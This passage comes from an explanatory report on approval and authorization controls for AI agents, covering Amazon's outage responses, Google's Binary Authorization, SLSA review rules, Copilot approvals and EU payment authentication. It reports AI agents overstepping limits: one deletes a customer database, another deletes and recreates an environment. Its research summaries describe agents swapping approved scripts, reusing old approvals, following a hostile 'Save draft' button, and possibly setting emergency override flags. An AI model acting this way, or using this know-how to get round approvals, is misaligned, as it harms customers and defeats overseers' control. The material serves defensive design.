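Railway's documentation describes a different feature, point-in-time recovery, that can cover this case. It keeps its recovery data in separate storage and restores the database as a second copy next to the original. The customer has to switch it on beforehand.

Railway also promised to make the scope of each token clearer. That would help customers choose among the existing scopes, but Crane had asked for tokens limited to specific operations.

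### Amazon's extra signatures

Six weeks before the PocketOS deletion, press reports described a different remedy at Amazon, whose shopping website had several outages in early March 2026. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that an internal briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and that somebody had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

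Amazon published a rebuttal on 11 March. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. By Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the error spread further than they should have. Amazon said its remedy was to fix the problem and update its internal guidance. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon specifically denied the senior sign-off rule.

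Internal documents obtained by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV describe a broader change. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems would have to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated checks, whether or not anyone had used AI. Amazon could therefore be right that it had no special rule for AI-assisted changes, even though many engineers who use AI now needed more approvals. It is unclear whether Amazon dropped the senior sign-off rule or never meant it as the newspaper understood it.

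The outages had different causes, so a signature would have helped with some more than others. On 5 March, the site failed for about six hours and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, according to the internal documents. Someone had deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. Adding a second reviewer does not stop people from skipping the process, and may tempt them to skip it more often by making it slower.

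On 2 March, wrong delivery times at checkout led to 120,000 lost orders. According to the documents, Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible. This is probably the incident with the outdated wiki. An experienced reviewer might have known that the wiki page was wrong, but a reviewer who checked the change against that page would have approved it. Correcting it helps both the AI tool and the people who read the page afterwards.

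An incident at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 looks more like PocketOS. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let the company's Kiro coding tool make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a cost-tracking service in part of China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (an account with the wrong permissions) and said that any tool or person could have caused the same problem. It introduced compulsory peer review for access to live systems. A colleague who reviews permissions when they are granted can prevent many bad actions with one decision, and the limits still apply when nobody is watching.

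Extra signatures also require enough reviewers. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that Amazon was prescribing more peer review while laying off thousands of the people who would have to do it. Amazon disputes that the job cuts caused more outages. Even so, reviewers at the company that doubled its output did not read more carefully when the number of changes rose, so if a rule requires two reviewers, both may only skim the change.

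Treadwell also promised "deterministic" safeguards, meaning fixed rules that produce the same result every time. For the 5 March outage, the relevant safeguard would be a deployment system that blocks any change without a recorded approval, much as Google's servers check that code has been reviewed before they run it. A sign-off rule alone would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway without submitting a change for approval.

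## Google's check that only reviewed code runs

For well over a decade, Google's servers have normally checked that a program able to read sensitive data comes from reviewed code before they start it. The check applies even if the person launching the program has every permission the job requires. Google calls it Binary Authorization for Borg. A binary is a program in the form a computer can run, and Borg is the system that assigns programs to Google's servers. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg starts more than four billion containers a week, each of which is a program packaged with the files it needs.

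Google built the check to stop an employee, or an attacker who has taken over an employee's account, from reading users' data by running their own program. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Google engineers Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, gives equal weight to honest mistakes, such as building a program from a copy of the code that contains unreviewed changes. The check works the same way in each case, so it also applies to an AI agent using an engineer's account.

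### From a reviewed change to a running program

A hypothetical service sends appointment reminders and reads telephone numbers from a customer database. Google Cloud's description, last updated in May 2024, sets out the steps a new version of such a service would go through.

Google keeps most of its code in one shared repository. A proposed change needs approval from at least one engineer other than its author and from the owners of the affected system, though one reviewer can often meet both requirements.

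A central build system then turns the approved code into a program in a locked-down environment that employees cannot interfere with. With each program, it issues a signed build record that lists the source code, outside components, build settings and a fingerprint of the finished program. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, so nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

Next, someone asks Borg to launch the program as the reminder service. To prove its identity to the customer database, the program needs a certificate from Borg's central controller. Before issuing one, the controller has Binary Authorization check the launch against the service's policy, which lists the conditions for using that identity. If the launch doesn't meet them, the program gets no certificate and Borg doesn't start it.

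Spradlin and colleagues divide the comparison into three tests. The signature must be genuine, the fingerprint in the record must match the program, and the contents of the record must satisfy the policy.

Now suppose an engineer on the reminder team adds a line that copies every telephone number to a file. She is one of the few people allowed to launch the service. If she builds the program on her laptop, it has no signed record. If she attaches the record from last week's version, the fingerprint doesn't match, and she can't forge a new record without the build system's key. She could have the official system build her unreviewed code, but the record would show that the code didn't come from the approved source. To run her program as the reminder service, she has to get a colleague to approve the change or set off an alarm.

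Her permission to launch the service therefore isn't enough. Railway's servers, by contrast, checked only the token and its permissions before deleting the PocketOS volume. In 2019, Google described the difference as a move from trusting an identity, and everyone who can use it, to trusting a specific piece of reviewed code. In *Deploy only what you trust*, which introduced a version of the check for Google's cloud customers, Guo points out that controlling who may launch software doesn't stop an authorised person in a hurry from skipping the tests.

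The build record has to list more than the source code. GCC, a widely used tool for turning source code into programs, has an option that replaces named parts of the code, so whoever starts a build can completely change what the program does. The commands in a build can also be malicious, so Spradlin and colleagues recommend running them in a separate environment without access to the signing key.

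### Changing the policy

By default, a service's policy requires that Google can trace the program to readable source code, that the code comes from the shared store, and that the launch settings have gone through the same review as the code. Google keeps the source code for at least 18 months, even if nobody submitted it to the shared store.

The rule about settings blocks an easy way to bypass the review. If the reminder service had a setting for its message provider's address, someone could divert every customer's messages without changing the program. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never launch a program from unreviewed code may launch an unreviewed setting without hesitation.

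The policy itself needs the same protection. If our engineer could edit it alone, she could remove the conditions, launch her program and put them back. Google treats every change to a policy as a code change that someone else must review.

The check also has to be at a point that every launch passes through, which Spradlin and colleagues call a choke point. They describe configuring the machines that run programs to accept requests only from the central controller, another example of complete mediation. If the machines also accepted requests directly from engineers, engineers could bypass the controller's policy, however strict it was.

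### The emergency override

During an outage, the quickest repair may be code that nobody has reviewed. Spradlin and colleagues give the example of an engineer who needs to direct traffic away from a failing system faster than the normal process allows. Google lets developers override the check by putting an emergency flag on the launch request. The flag also helps if Binary Authorization itself fails and blocks launches that should go ahead.

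The developer has to give a reason. Binary Authorization then logs the reason, the job's details, and a reference to a snapshot of the code. It also notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service's identity.

Each of these helps whoever investigates. The reason given is only the developer's own account, but the snapshot shows what ran, even if the developer has since deleted their copy. The service's owners know whether there was an outage at the time. The security team is less likely to feel the pressure of the outage or to excuse a colleague.

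An override like this can be safer than having none, because people in an emergency may otherwise find another way around the check. Meiklejohn restored his app during the concert through his hosting account, which his permit gate did not cover. In a larger company, somebody might keep a powerful password for emergencies, or an administrator might switch the check off for everyone for an hour. Attackers can use those routes too, possibly without leaving a reason, snapshot or alert. The official override adds little safety if those routes stay open. Once it works, the company can close them without leaving engineers helpless in an outage.

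The override does not prevent harm, because a program can copy a customer database in minutes and the alert may arrive after the copy is complete. The override therefore suits repairs to a service better than access to confidential data, where a leak cannot be undone.

Spradlin and colleagues also insist that overrides stay rare, because nobody can tell an attack from ordinary use when there are too many. Suppose a company averages three overrides a week and needs half an hour to investigate each one (these figures are invented). One person can investigate them all in an hour and a half. If overrides happen independently, a week with nine or more would occur about once in five years, so six extra ones would stand out. At an average of 80 a week, the investigations would take 40 hours, and a week with 86 would look normal.

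Real emergencies come in clusters, so the number of overrides alone can be misleading. A company should also compare overrides with its list of outages. Overrides on days without outages suggest that people are using the flag for convenience. If they keep citing slow reviews as the reason, speeding up reviews will do more good than warning them about misuse. Neither Google Cloud nor Spradlin and colleagues report how often Google's engineers use the flag.

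In an emergency, returning to an earlier version of a service should pass the check without a new review, because that version already has a signed build record from reviewed code. Meiklejohn's gate lacked this shortcut. A policy may still block very old versions, since an attacker could relaunch one with a known security hole.

An agent with an engineer's launch rights could set the emergency flag and write a convincing reason. The alerts would still go out, but a company that gives agents such rights would be wise to make the flag require something an agent can't supply, such as a person's touch on a physical security key.

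### Checking again after launch

At least once a day, Binary Authorization checks whether the jobs Borg has started conform to their current policies. It finds jobs that someone launched with the emergency flag and jobs that started before the owners tightened a policy, then notifies the owners, who have to deal with the problem. Without this check, a developer could launch an unreviewed repair in an emergency and forget it, and the code might run for months. Google Cloud offers its customers a similar check, which logs any running software that breaks the policy, including software started with an override.

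This is a form of reconciliation, and it needs good logs. A launch request on Borg referred to software packages and reserved computing resources described elsewhere, so Spradlin and colleagues had to combine three logs to repeat the decision later.

The later check also covers launches that went ahead because the decision service was unavailable. Spradlin and colleagues think companies often need to allow launches in that situation, especially when they first introduce the check. This departs from refusal by default, but it is easier to defend when the later check will examine the same launches within a day.

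Monitoring works less well as a substitute for blocking. Google at first only recorded which launches would have failed. This showed existing problems without disrupting anything, but Lees and Chuvakin report that the operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. Google now typically enforces the policy on new projects almost from the start, after a brief trial to confirm the rules are correct.

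### What keeps passing cheap

A person reviews a change once, and the resulting program can start any number of times. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports about 20,000 reviewed changes per working day at Google between 2014 and 2016, or roughly 100,000 a week. Even if that number has since grown tenfold, four billion container launches a week would mean about 4,000 launches for every human review.

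The automated check runs far more often, so it has to be fast. Google's target was 100 milliseconds, but an early version sometimes took several orders of magnitude longer. That version used a file's fingerprint to look up its build record in a database. Many builds produce an empty file as a by-product, and all empty files have the same fingerprint, so the check had to search millions of records. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the build record with the program.

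The slow version also gave useless explanations, such as that none of 497,129 records met the policy. A good refusal message shows the engineer which source the policy expected and which one the program came from. The team gave up a flexible policy language for a very limited one that allowed clearer messages. An engineer who can't work out why a launch failed has a strong reason to use the override.

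Human review at Google was also quick. Sadowski and colleagues analysed nine million changes and compared them with published figures from other companies.

| | Google | AMD | Three Microsoft projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lines changed | 24 | 44 | Between 44 and 263 |
| Usual number of reviewers | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Median time to approval | Under 4 hours | 17.5 hours | 14.7 to 19.8 hours |

Fewer than a quarter of Google's changes had more than one reviewer. Authors typically waited less than an hour for a first response on small changes and about five hours on very large ones. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of corrections. Software suggested reviewers and commented on routine matters such as formatting before a person had to.

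The median Google developer reviewed four changes a week, and the median time spent reviewing was 2.6 hours a week. That is very roughly 40 minutes per change, much longer than people spend on a permission prompt. Developers could spend this long because each had so few changes to review.

The study measured speed and satisfaction, but not what share of problems reviewers caught. All 44 engineers who answered a survey considered code review at Google valuable, but only two said that reviewers commenting on their latest change had found a bug. Most changes received no comments apart from the approval. The early employee who introduced code review at Google mainly wanted code that other people could understand, and saw finding bugs as a bonus.

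Even a light review makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to show the harmful code to a colleague and hope the colleague misses it. But the launch check can only confirm that somebody approved the change. If the reviewer approved it without examining the code, the program's build record will still be in order and the program will pass.

These figures predate AI coding tools. In April, Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) reported that 75% of new code was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. By October, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considered that percentage no longer relevant, and the company was tracking productivity and quality instead.

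In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey analysed comments that 1,110 Google engineers made about AI tools in the third quarter of 2025. They describe work shifting from code authors to reviewers, as it did at the company that doubled its output. They recommend dividing AI-written work into small changes and giving the author automated feedback before a reviewer sees the code. Neither source gives new waiting times, so nobody outside Google can tell whether a typical review still takes under four hours.

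### Where the check stops

Services that handle no sensitive data may have looser policies, and some turn the check off entirely. Other services can turn it off only in rare cases, with an approved exception. A service can also opt out of blocking at launch with adequate justification, though the daily check still applies.

Code from outside Google gets less scrutiny. When Google imports a new version of an open-source component, it verifies that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version. But it often doesn't have the same controls over every change the outside developers made. If a developer had hidden something harmful in the component, the build record would still list the component correctly, and the program would pass the check. Google's cloud customers can keep a central list of permitted outside software. The list makes a component easier to find and replace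 once someone knows it is vulnerable, but doesn't reveal the vulnerability.

Google Cloud also acknowledges that reviewing code before launch doesn't suit high-frequency data analysis or developing machine-learning code by repeated trial. A researcher may change one line, run the program and check the result dozens of times a day. With a four-hour wait before each run, they would manage two runs in a working day. Google uses other controls for this work, but the document doesn't specify them. Limiting which data an experiment can read would be an obvious candidate, since the researcher could then change the code freely without exposing users' data.

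For AI agents, the check's most important limit is that it approves programs, not what they later do. An agent's software could come from reviewed code, have a valid build record and properly receive a certificate that also lets it delete a customer database. The launch check would not stop the deletion. Review at launch works well for ordinary software because the code largely determines what the program will do. An agent chooses its actions while it is running, so the riskier ones need separate approval.

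### Who may approve an agent's change

Google put the main ideas behind Binary Authorization into a public standard called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which other organisations can use to show how they produced their software. Version 1.2 added four levels of requirements for source code, set out in SLSA's *Source*. The first level requires version control, the second a reliable history, and the third continuous enforcement of the organisation's own rules. The fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, a line of development such as the one a company releases from.

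The two-person rule was controversial. SLSA (2025) explains that it is the strongest available control against many attacks on source code, and one of the first that large companies adopt, but that projects with a single maintainer struggle to meet it. The three contributors therefore proposed making it the highest level, so that small projects could still reach the three lower levels. They also suggested that reviewers focus on security rather than details such as variable names.

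Under the rule, approval covers only the exact code that was reviewed. If the author changes anything during the review, someone has to review the change too, and approval for one branch doesn't automatically carry over to another.

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an agent doesn't count as one of the two people required for a change. One person can submit the change and another review it, or two people can review it. If a developer submits an agent's code under their own name, a colleague has to review it. If the agent submits the code from its own account, two people have to review it, and one of them can be the developer who gave the agent its task.

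SLSA also describes the attack that the rule has to prevent. Someone who can approve changes and also controls an automated account submits a change through that account, then approves it as themselves. The log shows two accounts, but only one person made the decision. A developer who gives an agent a task and approves the result is in the same position, even without bad intent. Many of the agent-written changes that Agarwal and colleagues studied were approved this way.

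SLSA allows organisations to exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside components, from two-person review. The exemption applies only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. It is debatable whether a coding agent could qualify. Even if a single developer can't alter the agent's software, they can change what it writes by giving it a different instruction, so exempting it would defeat the purpose of the rule.

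GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, lets developers approve a change they asked its Copilot agent to make, but their approval doesn't count towards the number the project requires (*Review output from Copilot*). Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says the rule is meant to ensure an independent review. The rule is slightly weaker than SLSA's highest level, because a project that requires one approval can accept a colleague's even if the developer who requested the change never read the code. It also has no effect on projects that don't require approvals.

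GitHub also requires approval before the tests. By default, the automated jobs that test Copilot's changes wait until a person allows them to run, because the jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets. The wait delays the test results a reviewer needs. In March, GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove the wait and accept the risk. Running the tests without access to secrets would largely remove the need to choose between the delay and the risk.

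In September, GitHub gave administrators an option to count an automated reviewer's approval towards the required number of approvals, which can reduce the number of human reviews (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Any new change to the code cancels the automated approval.

The announcement doesn't say whether Copilot may approve code that its own agent wrote. If it may, a project that requires one approval could merge such code without anyone reading it, and the project would not meet SLSA's highest level. Letting Copilot approve only changes to files such as documentation would save reviewers some time while keeping a second person involved in changes to the program itself.

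## Payment approvals tied to an exact amount and payee

An approval for one action should not work for any other. European payment companies have had to build approvals like this since September 2019. When someone pays online, their bank usually asks them to confirm in an app or with a code, and the confirmation works only for that payment.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets this requirement and calls the confirmation strong customer authentication. Payers must identify themselves with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code, which the payment company may accept only once. The company must also make sure that nobody can forge a code or derive a new one from an old one.

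For remote payments, the Regulation adds a condition called dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes the code invalid. The company must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Without that protection, a fraudster could show the payer €120 while collecting a valid code for €1,200.

One code may cover a batch of payments, but it has to be specific to the total and to the payees. As written, this rule would leave the code valid if somebody moved €1,000 from one payee to another, because the total and the names would stay the same. A company that lets an agent prepare its weekly supplier payments should tie the approval to each payee and the amount that payee receives.

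### Payments that skip the step

Payment companies may leave out strong authentication in several situations. These are the main ones for consumers.

| Payment | When the company may skip authentication |
|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | Up to €50, if earlier contactless payments since the last authentication total no more than €150 or number no more than five |
| Small remote payment | Up to €30, if earlier remote payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five |
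| Low-risk remote payment | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the company's fraud rate |
| Payee on the payer's trusted list | Any amount, but changing the list requires authentication |
| Repeated payment of the same amount to the same payee | Every payment after the first |
| Transfer between one person's accounts at the same bank | Any amount |

The running totals stop a thief from splitting a large payment into small ones to avoid approval. Without them, €1,200 could leave an account as forty payments of €30. If the company uses the €100 limit, at most €130 can go out before it has to ask for approval, because a payer who has spent exactly €100 may make one more payment of €30. If it counts payments instead, six can go through, totaling at most €180. An approval step for agents needs similar totals if it lets small actions through without approval.

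To use the low-risk exemption, the company must check each payment for warning signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or a known fraud pattern. It must also keep its own fraud rate at or below a ceiling, which is lower for larger payments.

| Largest payment exempted | Ceiling for remote card payments | Ceiling for remote transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
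| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type over 90 days. It includes both authenticated and exempted payments, and counts fraud even if the company later recovers the money. A card company with €5 of fraud in every €10,000 has a rate of 0.05%, so it may exempt payments of up to €250 but not €500. If the rate stays above a ceiling for two quarters in a row, the company must stop using the exemption in that range until its rate has been back within the limit for a quarter. Auditors check the method and the figures at least once a year.

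A company could grant its agents exemptions on the same terms, letting a type of action skip approval only while the measured rate of harm stays low. By contrast, a standing rule in a programmer's settings file stays in force after an accident unless somebody remembers to delete it. But the company would need to count the harm reliably. Banks learn of many losses from customers who notice missing money, whereas nobody may notice for months that an agent has deleted the wrong records.

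### A new law that keeps the old rules for now

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms* describes a new Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors approved the agreed texts on 22 April. According to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026), the Council adopted its formal position on 29 October by 27 votes to none.

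The new Regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Even if the EU publishes it before the end of 2026, the 2018 rules will govern payments until autumn 2028.

The Commission proposed extending "verification of payee" to all credit transfers, which are direct payments between bank accounts. In this check, the bank compares the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account. The check can reveal that the account belongs to someone other than the person the payer meant to pay, even when the authentication code is correctly tied to that account. The new provisions on this check apply six months after the rest.

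### Fraud with and without strong authentication

The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, which uses figures collected from payment companies, puts fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

For card payments within the area, the fraud rate without strong authentication was twice the rate with it. When the shop's payment company was outside the area, where European law may not require authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

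These ratios suggest that authentication works, but they don't measure its effect alone. Both groups mix payments in shops with payments online, and the fraud rate for remote card payments was 13 times the rate for non-remote ones. Part of the gap could therefore come from where people were paying.

Comparing fraud rates with and without strong authentication can give a misleading picture of its effect. Credit transfers with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without. The EBA and ECB explain that banks authenticate the larger and riskier transfers, and skip authentication mostly for those that rarely attract fraudsters, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts or through secure corporate systems. A company that compared its agents' approved and unapproved actions could easily make the same mistake and conclude that approval causes accidents.

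Fraud rates differ a good deal between the exemptions. In the second half of 2024, the fraud rate by value for remote card payments was 0.02% when the payee was on a trusted list, 0.08% when the company had judged the payment low-risk, and 0.11% for small payments. The rate for all remote card payments that year was 0.091%. Payments that companies judged low-risk were therefore only slightly safer than average, though they might have been worse without the screening.

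Companies that exempt a payment from authentication are liable if it turns out to be unauthorised, so they have a reason to be careful with exemptions. A software company that lets an agent skip approval, however, may well leave the loss with its customer.

### The same idea for an agent's actions

Suppose a company's purchasing agent tries to pay Lindner, an invented stationery supplier, €120 for printer paper. A separate payment service holds the bank credentials and acts as the enforcement point. The approver has a phone that the agent cannot control. Tying the approval to this payment takes six steps.

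1. **Write the payment in one standard form.** The service lists the paying account, the payee's name and account number, the amount in cents, the currency and the invoice number, always in that order. The amount becomes 12000. Without a standard form, "120" and "120.00" would look like different payments, and "1.200" would mean twelve hundred to a German reader and just over one to a British one.
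2. **Compute a digest.** A hash function turns the form into a short fingerprint, like those in Google's build records. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters, however long the input.
3. **Display the payment from the form.** The phone receives the whole form, shows "Pay €120.00 to Lindner" with the account number, and computes the digest itself. The agent's own description has no part in this display.
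4. **Sign.** If the approver agrees, the phone signs the digest together with a one-time number from the payment service and an expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes away. The signature requires a secret key that never leaves the phone.
5. **Recompute before paying.** The service writes the payment it is about to send in the standard form and computes the digest again. It pays only if the digest matches the signed one, the signature is genuine and the approval has not expired.
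6. **Use the approval once.** The service marks the one-time number as used before the money leaves.

In symbols, where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data, the phone produces

signature = Sign(secret key, H(form) ‖ one-time number ‖ expiry)

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but an agent could not create one even if it had read every file on the company's computers, the way the agent at PocketOS could read a stored token.

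There are several ways for the company to lose €1,200 when it meant to pay €120.

| What goes wrong | What happens |
|---|---|
| The agent changes the amount to €1,200 after the approval | The digest no longer matches, so the service refuses |
| The agent submits the approved €120 payment ten times | The first goes through and the other nine fail, because the number is already used |
| The agent requests €1,200 but describes it as €120 | The phone shows €1,200, and the approver has to notice |
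| The supplier's invoice says €1,200 by mistake | The phone shows €1,200, and the service pays if the approver agrees |

The first two failures are caught without anyone's attention. Catching the last two depends on the approver, who at least sees the true figure in the third row.

#### What belongs in the form

The form has to include everything that determines the effect of the action. If it contained the supplier's name but not the account number, the agent could keep the name and redirect the money. For a command that runs a script, the form needs a digest of the script's contents, because an agent could otherwise get approval for "cleanup.sh" and then rewrite the file. The expiry leaves less time for circumstances to change between approval and action, but they can still change.

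*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system that builds a standard form of this kind, called an action manifest, and checks where each part of it came from. For example, the form may include a validated path to a failed file, taken from an error log, but the word "approved" in the same log can't fill the approval field. Permission to carry out the action is a separate item. It names the operation, has an expiry and a one-time token, and covers only the action in that manifest.

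The system marks an approval as used before it acts, in a way that stops two simultaneous requests from both succeeding. If a service marked approvals as used only after paying, an agent could send the same request twice within a few milliseconds and have both accepted. Marking them first creates a smaller problem. If the service crashes between marking and paying, nobody knows whether the money left, and someone has to check with the bank before asking for a new approval. Santos-Grueiro considers it a separate task to guarantee that an outside service acts exactly once.

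He tested the system on 400 programming jobs. The agents completed 231 of them safely, and he observed no action taken without the required permission. The unfinished jobs show that an agent can stay within its permissions and still fail to do the work.

### A display that the agent cannot write

An ordinary approval prompt may take its wording from the agent or from the web page the agent is using. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft, but the page's only button, labelled "Save draft", sends 5,000 to a stranger's account. A prompt based on the label asks the user to approve "Save draft", which matches their request.

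Just before the agent presses a button, the Verifiable Action Card uses trusted code to read the transfer, recipient and amount from the fields the page is about to submit, rather than relying on the button's label. The browser displays these details in its own window frame, where the web page cannot hide or restyle them, and makes "Deny" the default choice. The card adds a warning if the user's instruction did not include the recipient or the amount, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is trying to submit something.

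When the data leaves the browser, the system compares the recipient and the amount with the approved ones. This catches a page that shows the right payee during approval and substitutes another when the agent submits the form.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. They used five models, but ran three of them on only some of the scenarios.

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
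|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary prompt | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The ordinary prompt barely helped, and agents completed almost as many tasks with the card as without it. A separate, smaller run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had similar results, with 80% of attacks succeeding without the card and none with it.

In these tests, a program following fixed rules played the approver, not a person. With the ordinary prompt, it refused only if the description contained an alarming word unrelated to the task, and with the card, it refused whenever the card showed a warning. The 0% result therefore means that the system either warned about each attack that reached the approval step or stopped it at the final comparison. People would not necessarily refuse every time, as the experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed.

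The comparison between the two prompts is still informative. The ordinary prompt contained nothing about a transfer, so even the most careful approver could not have caught the "Save draft" attack from it. Giving approvers better evidence helps only if that evidence describes the action that will run.

### Approvals that worked more than once

Developers can easily bind approvals incorrectly without noticing. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a system in which one component drafts an agent's actions, another decides on them, a third runs them and a fourth reviews the records. He tested it on 313 cases, including 31 in which the agent changed an approved action, forged an approval or reused an old one.

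The first version computed a digest of the agent's stated intention, but not of the file that would run, so an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and run the new version. In a test with real files, two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to the exact bytes of the script and had the component that runs the script recompute the digest just before running it. After that, none of the seven attempts ran anything.

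This second check raised the number of blocked attempts from 19 to 28 out of 31 (61.3% to 90.3%), and all 54 legitimate tasks still passed.

Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid for a single use raised the figure to 100%. The flaw was hard to see because the log showed an ordinary approval followed by an ordinary action. Jing found it only by submitting a used approval again. Any team that builds an approval step can run the same test in a few minutes.

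Limiting each approval to one payment also depends on reliable records. If the record of a payment disappears, a used approval looks unused. Jing's log lost 9.7% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.3% with eight programs. Making the programs take turns eliminated the loss, but each write took about four and a half times as long.

The time it takes to look up an approval depends on how the log is organised. Finding a recent approval in a log of 50,000 entries at first took 164 milliseconds, because the system read the whole file. After Jing changed it to start with the newest entries, the same search took less than one millisecond. The approver would not notice either delay, but the longer one would slow a service that handles thousands of actions.

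### Approving limits in advance

Requiring approval for every exact payment would defeat the purpose of an agent that buys things while its owner is asleep. The approver can instead sign a mandate, which sets limits rather than authorizing a single action. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, lets the user either sign an exact basket of goods or set conditions for a purchase that the agent makes later.

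Suppose the approver signs a mandate for up to €300 this month, with no single payment above €150, to Lindner and one other supplier. The payment service no longer checks whether the payment equals an approved one. It checks that the payee is on the list and that

amount ≤ €150 and amount + already spent ≤ €300

The first two payments of €120 go through immediately. A third would bring the total to €360, above the €300 limit, so the service refuses it or asks the approver. A payment of €1,200 fails even if nobody is available to review it. The company can lose at most €300, and the approver knew that figure when signing.

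The mandate needs the same protection as a single approval. The approver's phone has to show the limits from a standard form, and the signature has to cover all of them. The service also needs an accurate running total, or an agent could spend the €300 repeatedly.

Card payments already include something similar. A customer can give a merchant a mandate to collect later payments, such as a variable monthly bill, and must use strong authentication when granting it. In 2024, such payments made up 22% of remote card payments without strong authentication. Their fraud rate in the second half of the year was 0.12%, compared with 0.091% for remote card payments overall. Merchants who collect money this way may differ from others in other ways, so the higher rate isn't evidence that mandates cause more fraud.

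A mandate also lets the agent make some decisions that an exact approval leaves to a person. An agent with a €300 limit can buy the wrong paper or paper the company already has. The limits should therefore be tight where a mistake would be expensive and can be looser where the company can return the goods.

### What a valid approval leaves open

Binding ensures that the action that runs is the action the approver saw. It doesn't make the approver attentive or the action wise.

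In Jing's tests, recomputing the digest made no difference for commands that were dangerous from the start. With every approval request assumed to get a yes, the system let through 30.8% of 117 disguised dangerous commands with or without that check. Most of the testers who clicked "yes" to dangerous commands in Claude Code would presumably have signed them too.

Payment fraud figures show the same limit on a much larger scale. In 2024, 74% of credit transfer fraud by value involved fraudsters persuading the payer to send the money, up from 65% in 2023. Typically, someone poses as the victim's bank or a relative. The victim sees and confirms the correct amount and the account they were told to use, and the bank makes exactly that payment.

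By comparison, payments that a fraudster altered accounted for only about 1% of the value of transfer fraud in the second half of 2024. Dynamic linking targets this kind of fraud. The small share could mean that the rule works well, or that fraudsters have always had easier methods. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that manipulation of payers needs new countermeasures.

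If a forged letter says that the supplier Lindner has changed banks, the agent may believe it, update the account number and propose the usual €120 payment. The approver sees a familiar supplier and amount and signs, and every digest matches. Checking the name against the account might catch the fraud, and so might requiring a phone call to the supplier before using a new account number. The European rules for trusted payees require separate authentication to add an account to the list, which at least makes the change a separate, visible decision.

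A signed approval can also affect who pays for the mistake. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024. The EBA and ECB suggest this may be partly because banks treat every authenticated payment as one the customer authorised. A company that introduces signed approvals for its agents could similarly hold an employee responsible for the payment to the forged account, because the log would contain their valid signature. The signature proves that the employee approved the payment, but not that they had the time or information to recognise the fraud.

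## An audit of whether agent software obeys the decision

Even a valid signature doesn't show that an approved payment went out or that a rejected one didn't. In a November audit, *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models, the software that runs them, and public automation workflows carried out approved actions and blocked rejected ones. The models obeyed every rejection but left a few approved jobs unfinished. Two of the software packages dropped approved work, and some of the workflows went ahead after a rejection.

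### Two obligations

Suppose a customer of an online shop approves cancelling one order and rejects cancelling another. The agent has to cancel the first and leave the second alone.

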